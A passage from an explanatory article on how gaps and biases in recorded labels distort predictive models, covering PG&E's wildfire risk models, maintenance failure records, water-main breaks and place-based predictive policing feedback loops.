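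Orans and colleagues also cite a map on which the ignition model assigns a higher risk than the outage model does to the area around Paradise, a town that a wildfire destroyed in November 2018. They note that 13 large wildfires had burned within that fire's footprint since 1999. However, those fires are evidence of where fire spreads, while the ignition model is supposed to predict where power lines start fires.

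### One label for small and catastrophic fires

PG&E dealt with the size of fires in a separate model and multiplied the two results:

Risk = P(ignition) × consequence

The company estimated the consequence with software that simulated eight hours of fire from points along its lines, in the weather of the 452 worst fire days on record. It sorted the simulated fires into categories, mainly by the area burned and the number of buildings in their path. A catastrophic fire scored about 13,000, a destructive one about 7,000 and the rest close to zero. The consequence for each location was the average score of its simulated fires.

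Consequence largely determined the final ranking. Across the middle half of the squares in the conductor model, the probability of ignition varied less than threefold, while the consequence varied about 17,000-fold. PG&E acknowledged that ranking places by risk meant "largely prioritizing by Consequence". Mistakes in the ignition label therefore mattered less than they would have in a ranking based on ignitions alone, and mistakes in the fire simulations mattered more. E3 did not evaluate the simulations because it thought only forest fire experts should do so.

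Multiplying the two results also loses information about timing. The expected harm at a place is the sum, over every day of the season, of the chance of an ignition that day and the damage a fire would do if it started then:

Expected harm = Σ P(ignition on day d) × C(fire starting on day d)

PG&E multiplied the chance of an ignition at any time in the season by the average damage on the worst days. As a result, two lines through similar country get the same score if they are equally likely to start a fire during the season, even if one fails mostly in mild weather and the other, far more dangerous, fails mostly in hot, dry winds. PG&E knew that days of dangerous wind accounted for only a small minority of its ignitions, and its exploratory work found that the location of outages varied with wind direction. It hoped to model days of dangerous wind separately in a later version.

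### What E3's review established

Orans and colleagues concluded that the model suited its "relatively narrow" purpose of showing where on the network PG&E should concentrate its work. The model was less useful for choosing between repairs, because it included few of the factors that a repair would change. They recommended comparing MaxEnt with other methods, such as neural networks, before choosing it.

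E3 also asked PG&E for a list showing how the new model had changed where it chose to work, but PG&E could not supply one. The company's specialists chose the work after discussing the model's results with the modelling team, and nobody kept a formal record of their plans before and after those discussions. The review supports the claim that the model predicts ignitions better than its predecessor, but it does not show that crews went to more dangerous lines as a result.

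E3 found it encouraging that most of the equipment with the highest predicted chance of ignition was in the regulator's high-threat districts. This is weak evidence, because all the training fires came from those districts and the vegetation model used the district's threat level as an input. Some of the agreement therefore came from how the models were built, a problem Jacobs and Wallach warned about with measures that share a source.

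### Separating the fault from the fire

PG&E's *Wildfire Distribution Risk Model Version 4 (WDRM v4) Documentation* (2024) describes a later model, which the company planned to use for its 2026 wildfire plan. It splits the probability of ignition into two parts:

Risk = P(outage) × P(ignition | outage) × consequence

The probability of ignition is the chance that equipment fails or something hits it, multiplied by the chance that such an event starts a fire. Suppose a coastal line has a 10 per cent chance of an outage in a season, and one outage in 1,000 starts a fire. An inland line has a 2 per cent chance of an outage, but one in 50 starts a fire. The probability of ignition is then 0.01 per cent on the coast and 0.04 per cent inland. The inland line is four times as likely to start a fire, although it is only a fifth as likely to have an outage.

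With this structure, PG&E can learn from its many outages without treating each one as equally dangerous. It can also link risk to particular repairs, since replacing a worn part mainly changes the chance of an outage. Orans and colleagues already thought in 2021 that an outage-based model might become preferable once PG&E wanted to compare repairs, even if it predicted ignitions slightly less well.

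Version 4 has 23 models of what can go wrong. Fourteen cover equipment, such as fuses and transformers, and nine cover contact with outside objects, including squirrels, balloons and tree trunks. PG&E must know the cause of each past outage to assign it to the right model, and it has a problem like Con Edison's. The official cause may never be updated after the first worker's visit, so the company searches repair records and field notes for keywords, according to PG&E's *Distribution Event Probability Models Version 4 (DEPM v4) Documentation* (2024). If a note omits the cause or describes it in unexpected words, the search may assign the outage to the wrong model.

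The company also changed how it measures consequence. It trained the new consequence model on historical fires, lengthened the simulations from eight to 24 hours, and adjusted for how easily people could escape and firefighters could work. The model estimates acres burned, buildings damaged and probable deaths, and a formula combines these into one score.

These changes spread the estimated risk over more miles of line. In version 3, the riskiest 10,000 miles accounted for 80 per cent of the risk in the high-threat districts. In version 4, the same share was spread over 14,600 miles. PG&E attributes this mainly to the new measure of consequence. It says a new version does not make earlier work plans outdated or incorrect. But it also says the new measure redistributed risk across its territory, so some lines that earlier plans put first may now rank lower.

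### The harm of turning off the power

PG&E can prevent ignitions by cutting the power when dangerous weather is forecast, which it calls a Public Safety Power Shutoff. The prevented ignitions are missing from the model's data, and the shutoffs themselves cause a harm that the ignition label does not include.

A power line that is switched off during a windstorm cannot start a fire, so the record shows no ignition even if the line would have caused one. Similarly, a part that crews replace early has no recorded failure. If PG&E trained a model on such records without correction, the lines it switched off most often could look safe. The company left 2019 and 2020 out of its training data for this reason, although it still used 2019 for testing. Orans and colleagues warned that this solution could not last, because every later year would include shutoffs and there was no obvious way to know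 which fires those shutoffs had prevented. PG&E suggested using the damage that crews find on lines after a shutoff, such as a branch lying across a wire, as evidence of faults that might have caused fires.

A second safety measure distorts the records. Enhanced Powerline Safety Settings change how protective devices respond to faults, which causes more outages and fewer ignitions. PG&E estimated this effect from a 2021 trial on 160 circuits and removed it from the counts used to train version 4, because it wanted to predict what would happen without such measures. Version 4 is therefore trained partly on an estimate of what the records would have contained without the settings.

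Removing these effects makes the fire predictions more accurate but does not account for the harm of the extra outages. When the power goes off, food spoils, businesses close and people who depend on electric medical equipment may be in danger. Ignition counts include none of these harms, so a company judged only by ignitions could improve its results by switching off more lines for longer, whatever happened to its customers.

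PG&E uses a separate model, based on weather forecasts, to order shutoffs, and E3 did not review it. The omission from the planning model can still affect which lines the company repairs. Suppose burying one line would reduce fire risk by 10 points, and burying another would reduce it by 9 points but also spare 4,000 homes 30 hours each without power every year. The planning model ranks the first line higher, but the second should come first if avoiding those 120,000 household-hours without power is worth more than one point of fire risk. Orans and colleagues made the related criticism that PG&E ought to explain how its two models fit together, since long-term work on the network should reduce both fires and the need for shutoffs.

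PG&E's general formula for scoring risks already included lost power, measured in minutes of interrupted service. The formula gave safety a weight of 50 per cent, money 25 per cent, electricity supply 20 per cent and gas supply 5 per cent. But the 2021 model applied it only to the consequences of fires, and the company listed adding the consequences of shutoffs among its planned improvements. The 2024 description of version 4 still lists acres, buildings and deaths as the outcomes the consequence model estimates, and includes no estimate of the harm from shutoffs.

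Also counting minutes of lost service would make shutoffs visible, but those minutes are another proxy for harm. An hour without power counts the same for a household with a battery as for someone who needs an electric breathing machine. To measure the harm, a utility would also have to find out who lives along each line and what they use electricity for.

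## Machines, vehicles and water pipes: failures missing from the maintenance record

Like PG&E's shutoffs, ordinary maintenance keeps some failures out of the record, because mechanics replace many parts before they fail. Companies still train models on records of past failures, and those records have other gaps. The models' builders may define failure narrowly, staff may not write down what broke, and residents of some neighbourhoods may report fewer problems than others.

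### Parts replaced before they fail

Suppose a bus company tracks 100 pumps of type A and 100 of type B for two years. Its mechanics know that type A wears out quickly, so at the end of the first year they replace 60 type A pumps that still work but leave type B alone.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Failures in the first year | 20 | 10 |
| Pumps replaced while still working | 60 | 0 |
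| Original pumps left for the second year | 20 | 90 |
| Failures in the second year | 10 | 27 |
| Total recorded failures | 30 | 37 |

A model that learned from recorded failures would rate type A as safer, with a failure rate of 30 per cent against 37 per cent for type B. But among the original pumps that stayed in use for the second year, half of type A failed, compared with 30 per cent of type B. Type A appears safer because the mechanics maintained it better. If the company trusted the model and stopped replacing type A early, its buses would break down more often.

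Other simple ways of treating the 60 replaced pumps also give poor estimates. Dropping them gives type A a failure rate of 75 per cent, since 30 of the remaining 40 pumps failed, while counting them as failures gives 90 per cent. Karazian, Papapetrou and colleagues (2026), in *SurvCF(t)*, warn that both practices bias the estimates. They tested their own method partly on data from the vehicle maker Scania. They note that such datasets usually contain few failures, because industrial equipment is reliable and many records end with the machine still running.

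Survival analysis, which statisticians first developed to study how long people live, keeps each pump in the calculation for as long as anyone observed it. For each period it estimates the hazard, h, which is the share of parts that fail among those in use at the start of the period. The chance that a part survives t periods is then:

S(t) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ)

The 60 type A pumps that were replaced early count as survivors in the first year and drop out of the second. The hazard for type A is therefore 20/100 in the first year and 10/20 in the second, and the chance of surviving both years is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Without early replacement, an estimated 60 per cent of type A pumps would fail within two years. The same calculation gives 37 per cent for type B. Machine learning versions of this method let the hazard depend on sensor readings. Training rewards the model for predicting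 a high risk at the moment a part failed, and for predicting that a censored part would last at least until its record ended.

The estimate of 60 per cent assumes that the replaced pumps would have failed at the same rate as those the mechanics left in place. This assumption fails if the mechanics inspect the pumps before choosing which to replace. If they picked the most worn pumps, and 48 of those 60 would have failed in the second year, the true figure is 78 per cent. The failure records are the same in both cases, because nobody ran the replaced pumps until they broke. Survival analysis can allow for differences in wear if the company measured them, but not if the mechanics chose pumps by a noise they did not record.

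Barcelona's bike-sharing system, Bicing, gives an idea of how common censoring is and how large the errors of survival models can be. *Cycling into the workshop* (Grau-Escolano, Bassolas and Vicens, 2024) combined trip data with 310,000 maintenance operations from September 2020 to January 2023 to predict how many days brake pads, wheel spokes and chains would last. Most of the censored parts were still in use when the data ended. The table gives the root mean square errors of the most accurate of four survival models, a neural network called DeepSurv. This measure gives extra weight to large misses.

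| Part | Censored records | Average life of replaced parts | Error of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake pads | 15.1% | 88 days | 29 days |
| Wheel spokes | 16.2% | 63 days | 19 days |
| Chains | 49.6% | 279 days | 44 days |

The errors would probably be larger in a working repair shop. The researchers measured them only on parts with a recorded replacement, which left out half of the chain records. The model's inputs also included the total distance a bike had travelled during the part's life. Parts that last longer cover more distance, so this input partly reveals how long the part lasted, and a workshop would not know it when fitting a new chain. All four models used the censored records, so comparing them does not show how much accuracy a model would lose by ignoring those records.

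### Estimating what maintenance prevented

Survival analysis estimates how long a part will last. To decide how much maintenance to do, a company also needs to know how many failures each machine would have with more or less servicing, much as Sheth and colleagues' model estimated hospital visits with and without care management. Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Prescriptive Maintenance with Causal Machine Learning*, using data on more than 4,000 contracts, each to maintain a customer's machine for a fixed price.

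The provider wants to choose the number of services, t, that gives machine i the lowest total cost:

Cost(t) = cₛ × t + cₒ × Oᵢ(t) + c_f × Fᵢ(t)

Oᵢ(t) is the number of overhauls the machine would need with t services, and Fᵢ(t) is the number of failures it would have. The other terms are the costs of a service, an overhaul and a failure, which averaged €73, €207 and €104 after the researchers rescaled them for confidentiality. Each contract shows the result of only one level of servicing. The provider may also have serviced a type of machine more often because it was known to fail, so a simple comparison of heavily and lightly serviced machines would be misleading.

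The researchers filled in the missing results with a method called SCIGAN, which trains two neural networks against each other. One generates estimates of the overhauls and failures a machine would have had with other levels of servicing, and the other is trained to distinguish these estimates from the real result. The researchers then fitted an ordinary predictive model to the real results and the estimates together.

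Since no real record contains the missing results, the researchers tested SCIGAN on simulated outcomes generated from the real machines' characteristics. Its schedules cost 7 per cent more than the ideal ones on average. Schedules from a neural network that ignored the past servicing policy cost 11 per cent more, and giving every machine the same number of services cost 24 per cent more. When the simulation assigned servicing at random, SCIGAN and the neural network performed about equally well. SCIGAN's advantage grew as past servicing depended more strongly on the type of machine.

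The test does not establish that the provider would save money in practice. The method requires that similar machines have received different amounts of servicing, which a company can check. It also requires that the data contain everything that influenced both past servicing and later failures, which Vanderschueren and colleagues acknowledge nobody can test. Their simulation met this second condition by design, because it generated failures from recorded characteristics, the level of servicing and random noise. Real mechanics may act on things that aren't in the database, and the causal method would then have the same weakness that survival analysis had with the worn pumps.

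### What the builders count as a failure

Even when a maintenance record is complete, the label can leave out some failures. *Cycling into the workshop* counted any replacement as a failure, so a brake pad that a mechanic changed early counted as failed. But it excluded inner tubes from the parts it tried to predict, because their failures were too random. That is sensible for a study of wear, but a company that used the predictions to judge which bikes were safe to ride would be ignoring punctures.

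Dhande, Ma and colleagues (2025) made a similar choice in *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance*. The researchers, who work for the company Causify AI, compared eight models on a synthetic dataset of 10,000 computer-controlled machine tools. The dataset contains failures from tool wear, overheating, power problems and overstrain, plus 19 "random" failures. Every machine had a 0.1 per cent chance of a random failure whatever its sensors showed, so no model could have predicted these failures, and the researchers left them out of the target.

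A factory would still have to pay for the random failures excluded from the target. The test set had 2,000 machines and 66 failures. Each missed failure cost $25,000, so the total without any prediction was $1.65 million. The best model reduced this cost by 70.8 per cent. At the dataset's rate, random failures would add about four breakdowns, or roughly $95,000, that no model could prevent. Including them lowers the saving to about 67 per cent. The difference is small here because random failures are rare. The creators of a synthetic dataset know which failures are random because they wrote the rule that produces them. In a real factory, a failure may look random only because no sensor measures its cause, and excluding it from the target removes a reason to install such a sensor.

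Each Porto metro train has a compressor on its roof that supplies air to the suspension and other systems, and the operator has to take the train out of service if the compressor fails. In *A Benchmark dataset for predictive maintenance*, Veloso, Gama and colleagues (2022) published almost 11 million readings taken from one compressor between January and June 2022. The company's maintenance reports listed only three failures in that time, two air leaks and one oil leak, and the researchers used these as the ground truth for others to test their algorithms against.

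With only three failures, a single miss lowers an algorithm's detection rate from 100 to 67 per cent, and any omission from the reports also matters. The train recovered by itself from one of the air leaks. If it had also recovered from a leak that nobody reported, the dataset would label those hours as normal, and detecting the leak would count as a false alarm. There is no evidence that this happened, but the reports alone could not reveal it.

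### Faults that the paperwork loses

A technician may repair a fault without recording clearly what was wrong. In *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework*, Malyi, Shek and colleagues (2026) examined 16,316 maintenance records covering 9.2 years at 31 onshore wind farms. They used GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI, to identify the type of failure from the technicians' notes. It identified one in 71.5 per cent of the records. Another 7.4 per cent described work that did not involve a failure, such as an upgrade, and the remaining 21.1 per cent (3,441 records) were labelled "not enough information".

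That last figure overstates how often the notes were uninformative. In most of these cases the software applied the label automatically because the model could not establish what work the technician did. The study's first author checked a sample of 800 records, of which 169 had no identified failure type, and agreed with that outcome in only 79 cases. Some of the other 90 notes described a recognisable problem, and some described work that was not a repair. If the sample is representative, about a tenth of all records give too little information to say what failed. The true share could be higher, because the author also rejected 70 of the 570 specific failure types the model had assigned, some of them for including details the notes did not support.

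The missing information is often basic. Some notes contain only an alarm, a list of outstanding work, or a phrase such as "work completed" or "see details". In 1,251 records, nobody had entered a code for the turbine part involved, and the model could supply one for only 496.

The codes can also hide a type of failure. A turbine's pitch system turns the blades to control how much wind they catch. Under the old codes, pitch work was filed under rotor blades or hydraulics, so an engineer counting failures by code would have blamed those parts. After Malyi and colleagues added a category for the pitch system, its share of the records that might describe a failure rose by almost 10 percentage points.

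Engineers can guard against unreliable records by requiring more than one source for each failure. Poland, Ravi and Helian (2026), in *Long-Horizon Transformer—Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi-Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance*, did this for 72 machines in nine factories. They compared operators' logs, fault codes from the machines' controllers and maintenance records, and accepted a failure if at least two of the three supported it. Experts reviewed ambiguous cases. Their model predicted whether a confirmed failure would occur in the next 30 days. It flagged 80 per cent of the periods that contained a failure, and 82 per cent of its warnings were correct.

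The rule removes false reports, but it may also drop real failures that only one source noticed. Suppose each source independently records 70 per cent of real failures. At least two of them will then record 78 per cent of failures, and the other 22 per cent will be lost unless the experts include them. Now suppose the controller has no code for a certain kind of fault. The operator and the maintenance staff must then both record it, which they will do for only 49 per cent of these faults. A model trained on these labels would underestimate how often that kind of fault occurs more than it would for others, even though every label had passed the check.

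Planned maintenance did not count as a failure either. Poland and colleagues point out that factories repair machines before they fail, so the researchers chose to predict failures within a fixed period instead of a machine's remaining life. But if mechanics fix a worn bearing during a planned service and fewer than two sources report a fault, the machine is labelled healthy. The bus company's records contain the same error for pumps it replaced early.

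### Failure types that nobody labelled

Researchers have tried to recover missing failure types from sensor data as well as from technicians' notes. Fu, Disanayaka Mudiyanselage and colleagues (2026), in *Prognostics of Multisensor Systems with Unknown and Unlabeled Failure Modes*, observe that companies often replace or discard failed equipment without investigating the cause. Most earlier methods needed to know how many types of failure existed. The new method works this out by grouping machines whose sensor readings changed in similar ways before they failed. It treats the readings x from each machine as coming from a mixture of failure types:

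p(x) = π₁F(x | type 1) + π₂F(x | type 2) + …

Here π is how common each type is, and F describes the readings that type tends to produce. The number of types isn't fixed, because the method can start a new group when a machine's readings fit none of the existing ones well, and can merge two groups that turn out to be alike. A neural network then uses the groups to predict how long other machines will last, and the prediction errors help refine the groups. In tests on simulated data and aircraft engines, the method did as well as existing ones or better.

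Each group is only a pattern in the sensor readings, so an engineer still has to open some of the machines to find out what broke. The method can separate two types of failure only if they produce different readings. It also starts from machines that somebody recorded as failed, so it cannot find failures that never entered the record.

Dhande and colleagues took a different approach and wrote what engineers know about each cause into the model. Their model has a separate equation for each of the four predictable causes, and combines them on the assumption that a machine keeps working only if it escapes all four:

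P(failure) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)

The researchers trained the model only on whether each machine failed. It still identified the cause perfectly for three of the four types of failure. The exception was tool wear, which is partly random in this dataset. This was an easy test, because the synthetic data came from rules that closely resemble the model's equations. The model also has no equation for a fifth cause, so it would assign any new kind of failure to one of the existing four.

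### Whose leaks and potholes enter the record

Gaps in the repair records for water pipes can affect some residents more than others. Syracuse, New York, has about 200 water main breaks a year. Kumar, Rizvi and colleagues (2018), in *Using Machine Learning to Assess the Risk of and Prevent Water Main Breaks*, built a model to predict which of the city's 5,263 blocks would have a break in the next three years. The city could afford to replace the mains on about 52 blocks in that time, so the researchers judged the model by its predictions for the 1 per cent of blocks it ranked as riskiest.

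On past data, 62 per cent of those blocks had a break. The figure would have been 48 per cent for the blocks with the most earlier breaks, 10 per cent for those with the oldest pipes and 8 per cent for blocks chosen at random. The city then began a trial covering 2016 to 2018, and by the end of 2017 there had been 33 breaks on the 52 riskiest mains. One main can break several times, so the number of correct predictions may be lower than 33.

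The labels came from the water department's work orders, which used the single category "Main Break/Leak" for everything from a small crack to the collapse of a street. Like PG&E's ignition label, this category doesn't record severity. A block with a high chance of a small crack will rank above one with a lower chance of a collapse, even if the collapse would do far more damage.

As with Con Edison's trouble tickets, a leak enters the work orders only if someone reports it, and a slow one may run for months where many homes stand empty. Syracuse has lost about 35 per cent of its population since 1950. If leaks in emptier or poorer districts went unreported more often, the missing reports would lower the model's risk estimates there in two ways, because it used earlier breaks both as labels and as an input. This bias is plausible, but no published study appears to have compared recorded and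 actual leaks across the city's neighbourhoods. The same bias could affect other utilities, such as Raleigh Water in North Carolina, which uses machine learning to predict which of its pipes will break.

ELGL's local-government series *Chief Data Officer* describes the same problem with potholes. Cities often fill potholes in response to complaints, so a neighbourhood whose residents seldom complain can have many potholes and few recorded repairs. This bias is also plausible but unmeasured. A city could measure it by inspecting a random sample of streets. Researchers have used duplicate complaints to estimate reporting rates for other problems.

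The evidence of unequal treatment is firmer in leak detection, where software looks for leaks in sensor data instead of waiting for reports. Strotherm, Ashraf and Hammer (2024), in *Fairness-enhancing classification methods for non-binary sensitive features*, divided water networks into areas and tested whether the software performed equally well for the customers in each. Typical methods did not, and they developed alternatives that reduced the differences. Their evidence comes from two test networks, one of them very simple. They also grouped customers by location, not by income or race, so the results do not show that the software disadvantages poor or minority residents. To find that out, a city would have to check who lives in the areas where its software misses leaks and who lives where it doesn't.

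A city can make fairness an explicit aim when it decides which pipes to renew. Mohanavelu and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitatively Incorporating Social Equity in Water Network Maintenance and Rehabilitation Decision-Making*, compared three policies in a computer model of a pipe network in Portland, Oregon. The first maximised the network's overall performance, the second also improved access for disadvantaged groups, and the third minimised the gap between those groups and everyone else. Both policies with a fairness aim narrowed the gap in pipe condition between richer and poorer neighbourhoods without large economic costs.

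Such a policy still relies on accurate information about the pipes. If a city judges the pipes' condition by reported breaks, and poorer districts report a smaller share of their breaks, the pipes there will look better than they are. The city would then stop renewing them too soon, even though it was trying to treat every neighbourhood equally.

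## Policing places: recorded crime in place of crime

Police forces learn about most problems when somebody reports them. They also record offences that officers come across on patrol, so the records depend partly on where commanders send officers. Place-based predictive policing uses these records to forecast where crime will happen next. More than 30 of the 50 largest American police forces had deployed a predictive policing system or were exploring one by 2016, according to a survey cited by Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*.

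### From incident records to a patrol map

The software divides a city into small squares and forecasts the crime in each. PredPol, one of the largest American vendors, published its method, which adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks. The expected rate of crime in a square at time t is:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's usual rate, and the sum covers the crimes recorded there at earlier times tᵢ. Each recorded crime raises the forecast, because burglars often return to the same streets. θ is the expected number of follow-on crimes per crime, and ω is how quickly the effect fades. Every day the software picks the squares with the highest forecasts, officers patrol them, and the new records enter the next forecast, while unrecorded crimes add nothing to either term.

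The records may be arrests, incidents that officers discover themselves, or crimes that the public reports. Arrests depend heavily on police strategy. In Isaac's example, New York's police changed where and how strictly they enforced the law against possessing marijuana in public. Arrests for this offence rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003 and moved from transit and tourist areas towards public housing. A model trained on those arrests would have forecast a surge of crime in public housing.

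Victims and witnesses report about 80 per cent of recorded crime, and police at the scene report about 6 per cent, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). An officer must still decide whether to record what a caller describes. These shares also vary by offence, because a burglary has a victim who may call the police and a drug sale usually does not.

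### Drug crime in Oakland

Health surveys also measure drug use, so police records can be tested against them. Lum and Isaac (2016) did this for Oakland, California, in *To predict and serve?*. They began with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents who resemble the real ones, with gender, age, race, household income and home location based on the 2010 census (American Mathematical Society). They then used a 2011 national survey to estimate the chance that a person with each set of traits had used illegal drugs, and mapped the result.

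Estimated drug use was spread across Oakland, roughly in line with population. Drug arrests were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two largely non-white, low-income areas that had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. When Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011, it targeted the same areas. Compared with White residents, Black residents would have experienced targeted patrols at about twice the rate and people of other races at 1.5 times the rate, although estimated drug use was similar in all three groups.

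Lum and Isaac also simulated what would happen if patrols found more crime. They added 20 per cent to the crimes observed in each targeted square and gave the algorithm the enlarged record. The gap between its forecasts for targeted squares and those for other squares kept growing. The 20 per cent increase was an assumption, and no officers followed these forecasts.

PredPol objected that it left drug crime out of its predictions because officers can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. Isaac replied that a PredPol lobbyist had offered drug-crime prediction to San Francisco's police, and that the US National Institute of Justice had included drug crime in a forecasting competition.

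Another objection is that people do not always use drugs at home, where the estimate places them. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answers that about 65 per cent of the incidents concerned possession, and that most drug use happens indoors. The remaining third or so, mainly dealing, may cluster far from users' homes. The survey was also national, so the estimate could not reveal a neighbourhood where drug use was unusually common for its demographic mix. These errors are unlikely to explain a 200-fold gap, but they would matter if the gap were small.

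### The feedback loop

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues analysed the loop mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017). They imagined a precinct with one officer and two areas, A and B, and represented its records as balls in an urn, each labelled A or B. Each day the precinct draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the officer to the area on the label. If the officer finds a crime there, the precinct adds another ball with the same label. The share of balls labelled B is therefore both the estimate of B's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes there.

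If the two areas have equal crime, the split of patrols eventually settles at a value that depends on the starting records and chance, and more data will not correct an imbalance in those records. If they contain 60 crimes in A and 40 in B, for example, A's final share of patrols will usually fall between 50 and 70 per cent, and would average 60 per cent over many repetitions.

Now suppose the officer has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime on a visit to A and an 11 per cent chance on a visit to B. Area B has 11/21, or 52.4 per cent, of the crime. If n is the number of balls for each area, the chance that the next ball added is for B is:

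0.11 n_B / (0.10 n_A + 0.11 n_B)

| B's current share of balls | B's expected share of new balls |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 60% | 62.3% |
| 75% | 76.7% |
| 90% | 90.8% |

The new balls reflect the true split only when the officer visits both areas equally often. Otherwise B's share of the new balls stays slightly above its share of the urn, so its share of the urn keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues proved that it eventually reaches 100 per cent.

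The proof puts no limit on how long the runaway takes. If an urn started with ten balls for each area and every step followed the average, the precinct would have to record more than 300 billion crimes before B's share reached 90 per cent. With areas this similar, the starting records and early luck matter far more in practice than the runaway. The loop runs faster if the crime rates differ more or the system discards old records. In a simulation based on estimated drug use in two parts of Oakland, the rates were 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, and each ball had a 1 per cent chance of being removed each round. Within 1,000 days, essentially all patrols were going to the first area, which should have received 56.7 per cent.

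The complete runaway also requires that only officers' discoveries enter the record. If the public's reports count equally and reflect true crime, the paper's formula gives B a final share of 53.6 per cent in the example above, close to the correct 52.4. The error grows with the difference in crime rates. In Ensign and colleagues' simulations of PredPol itself, the system seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported incidents.

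The proposed correction discards a larger share of the records from places that officers visit more often. Suppose an officer spends 9,000 of 10,000 days in B and 1,000 in A, and finds 990 crimes in B and 100 in A. The precinct keeps a random 10 per cent of the records from B and 90 per cent of those from A, which leaves about 99 and 90. B's share is then 52.4 per cent, which is correct. When PredPol received records filtered this way, its simulated forecasts fluctuated around the correct split, without any change to the software.

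The correction depends on the model's assumption that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they search people more aggressively in B, the corrected record will still exaggerate crime there, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might then fail. The model also assumes that patrols do not prevent crime. If patrols do prevent crime, they lower the record in the places they protect, and the software may send officers elsewhere.

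### Do victims' reports solve the problem?

PredPol said it used neither arrests nor drug offences, and the makers of a rival product, HunchLab, said their crime data came from victims. Victims' reports are not generated by officers on patrol, so using them should weaken the feedback loop. But these reports are not fully independent of policing. Isaac cites a study of 26 large American cities in which a 10 per cent increase in officers per resident was associated with a 1.54 per cent increase in the reporting rate for household thefts.

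Victims' reports are also incomplete. In 2018 Americans reported 63 per cent of robberies to the police but only 25 per cent of rapes and sexual assaults. If reporting rates vary between places as well as offences, the forecasts will be skewed towards places where people report more. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, tested this with a simulation based on Bogotá, Colombia. The city's chamber of commerce had asked about 10,000 people in 2014 whether they had been victims of crime that year and whether they had told the police. The survey covered 19 districts. Depending on the district, 5 to 18 per cent of people had been victims, and 13 to 33 per cent of those victims had reported it.

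The researchers simulated six years of crimes to match these rates, then trained two models similar to PredPol's, one on all the crimes and the other only on the reported ones. Each day, each model selected the 50 kilometre-wide squares with the highest forecasts. The last column of the table shows how much true crime a square needed, on average, before the model trained on reports would select it. The figures are expected crimes per day in a scaled-down city, so only their relative sizes matter.

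| District | Victims of crime | Victims who reported it | True crime needed for selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 12% | 15% | 0.73 |
| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 0.62 |
| Puente Aranda | 14% | 32% | 0.32 |
| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 0.27 |

The model trained on all crimes had a threshold of about 0.5 in every district that regularly had hot spots. When the model was trained only on reported crimes, a square in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to be selected. Usaquén had the highest victimization rate in the city, but this second model selected only about a fifth as many squares there as it should have, and about a quarter too many in Kennedy.

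Correcting each forecast by dividing it by the district's reporting rate brought the number of selected squares in most districts closer to the correct figure, but often selected the wrong squares. Suppose two squares in Usaquén have 10 and 20 crimes, and victims happen to report two in each. Dividing by the district's reporting rate of 0.13 gives about 15 for both, so the police still cannot tell which is worse. Akpinar and colleagues concluded that a full correction would need a reporting rate for every square, which no survey could realistically provide. Patrols also need to know where crimes happened, but surveys usually record where victims live.

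The errors did not consistently favour rich or poor districts. Usaquén is one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, and the overpatrolled districts ranged from middle class to poor. American evidence is similarly mixed. In one study that Akpinar and colleagues cite, victims reported 44 per cent of assaults in which both victim and attacker were Black, compared with 25 to 33 per cent for other combinations. One therefore cannot assume that reports always understate crime in Black neighbourhoods.

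Crime reporting can also change suddenly. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites research finding that reporting depends more on whether residents believe the police are just and legitimate than on how effective they think the police are. Isaac describes a study estimating that residents of minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat a man named Frank Jude. Software trained on those calls could register the loss of trust as a fall in crime.

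Some newer work still does not account for differences in crime reporting between neighbourhoods. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) treated Baltimore's recorded crimes as all the crimes that had happened, then applied one reporting rate to every neighbourhood, so its simulation cannot show the effect of unequal reporting. The paper acknowledges both simplifications. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's reports with those of similar areas and flags unusual patterns, but it does not estimate how much crime is missing from the records.

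### What the Los Angeles trial could detect

Simulations cannot show how officers behave when they receive a map. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, used arrest records from a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet across, and patrolled them when they had time. PredPol's algorithm chose the boxes on randomly selected days and a police analyst chose them on the others, but the officers did not know which. The maps targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars, and the algorithm used crime reports, not arrests.

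The shares of arrests involving Black, Latino and White people did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, either across the divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). On algorithm days, total arrests were unchanged in two divisions and slightly lower in the third. Arrests inside the boxes, however, were about twice as common when the algorithm had chosen the boxes. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm's success in choosing places with more crime. Arrests per reported crime were similar in two divisions but fell from 14.9 to 8.5 per cent in Foothill.

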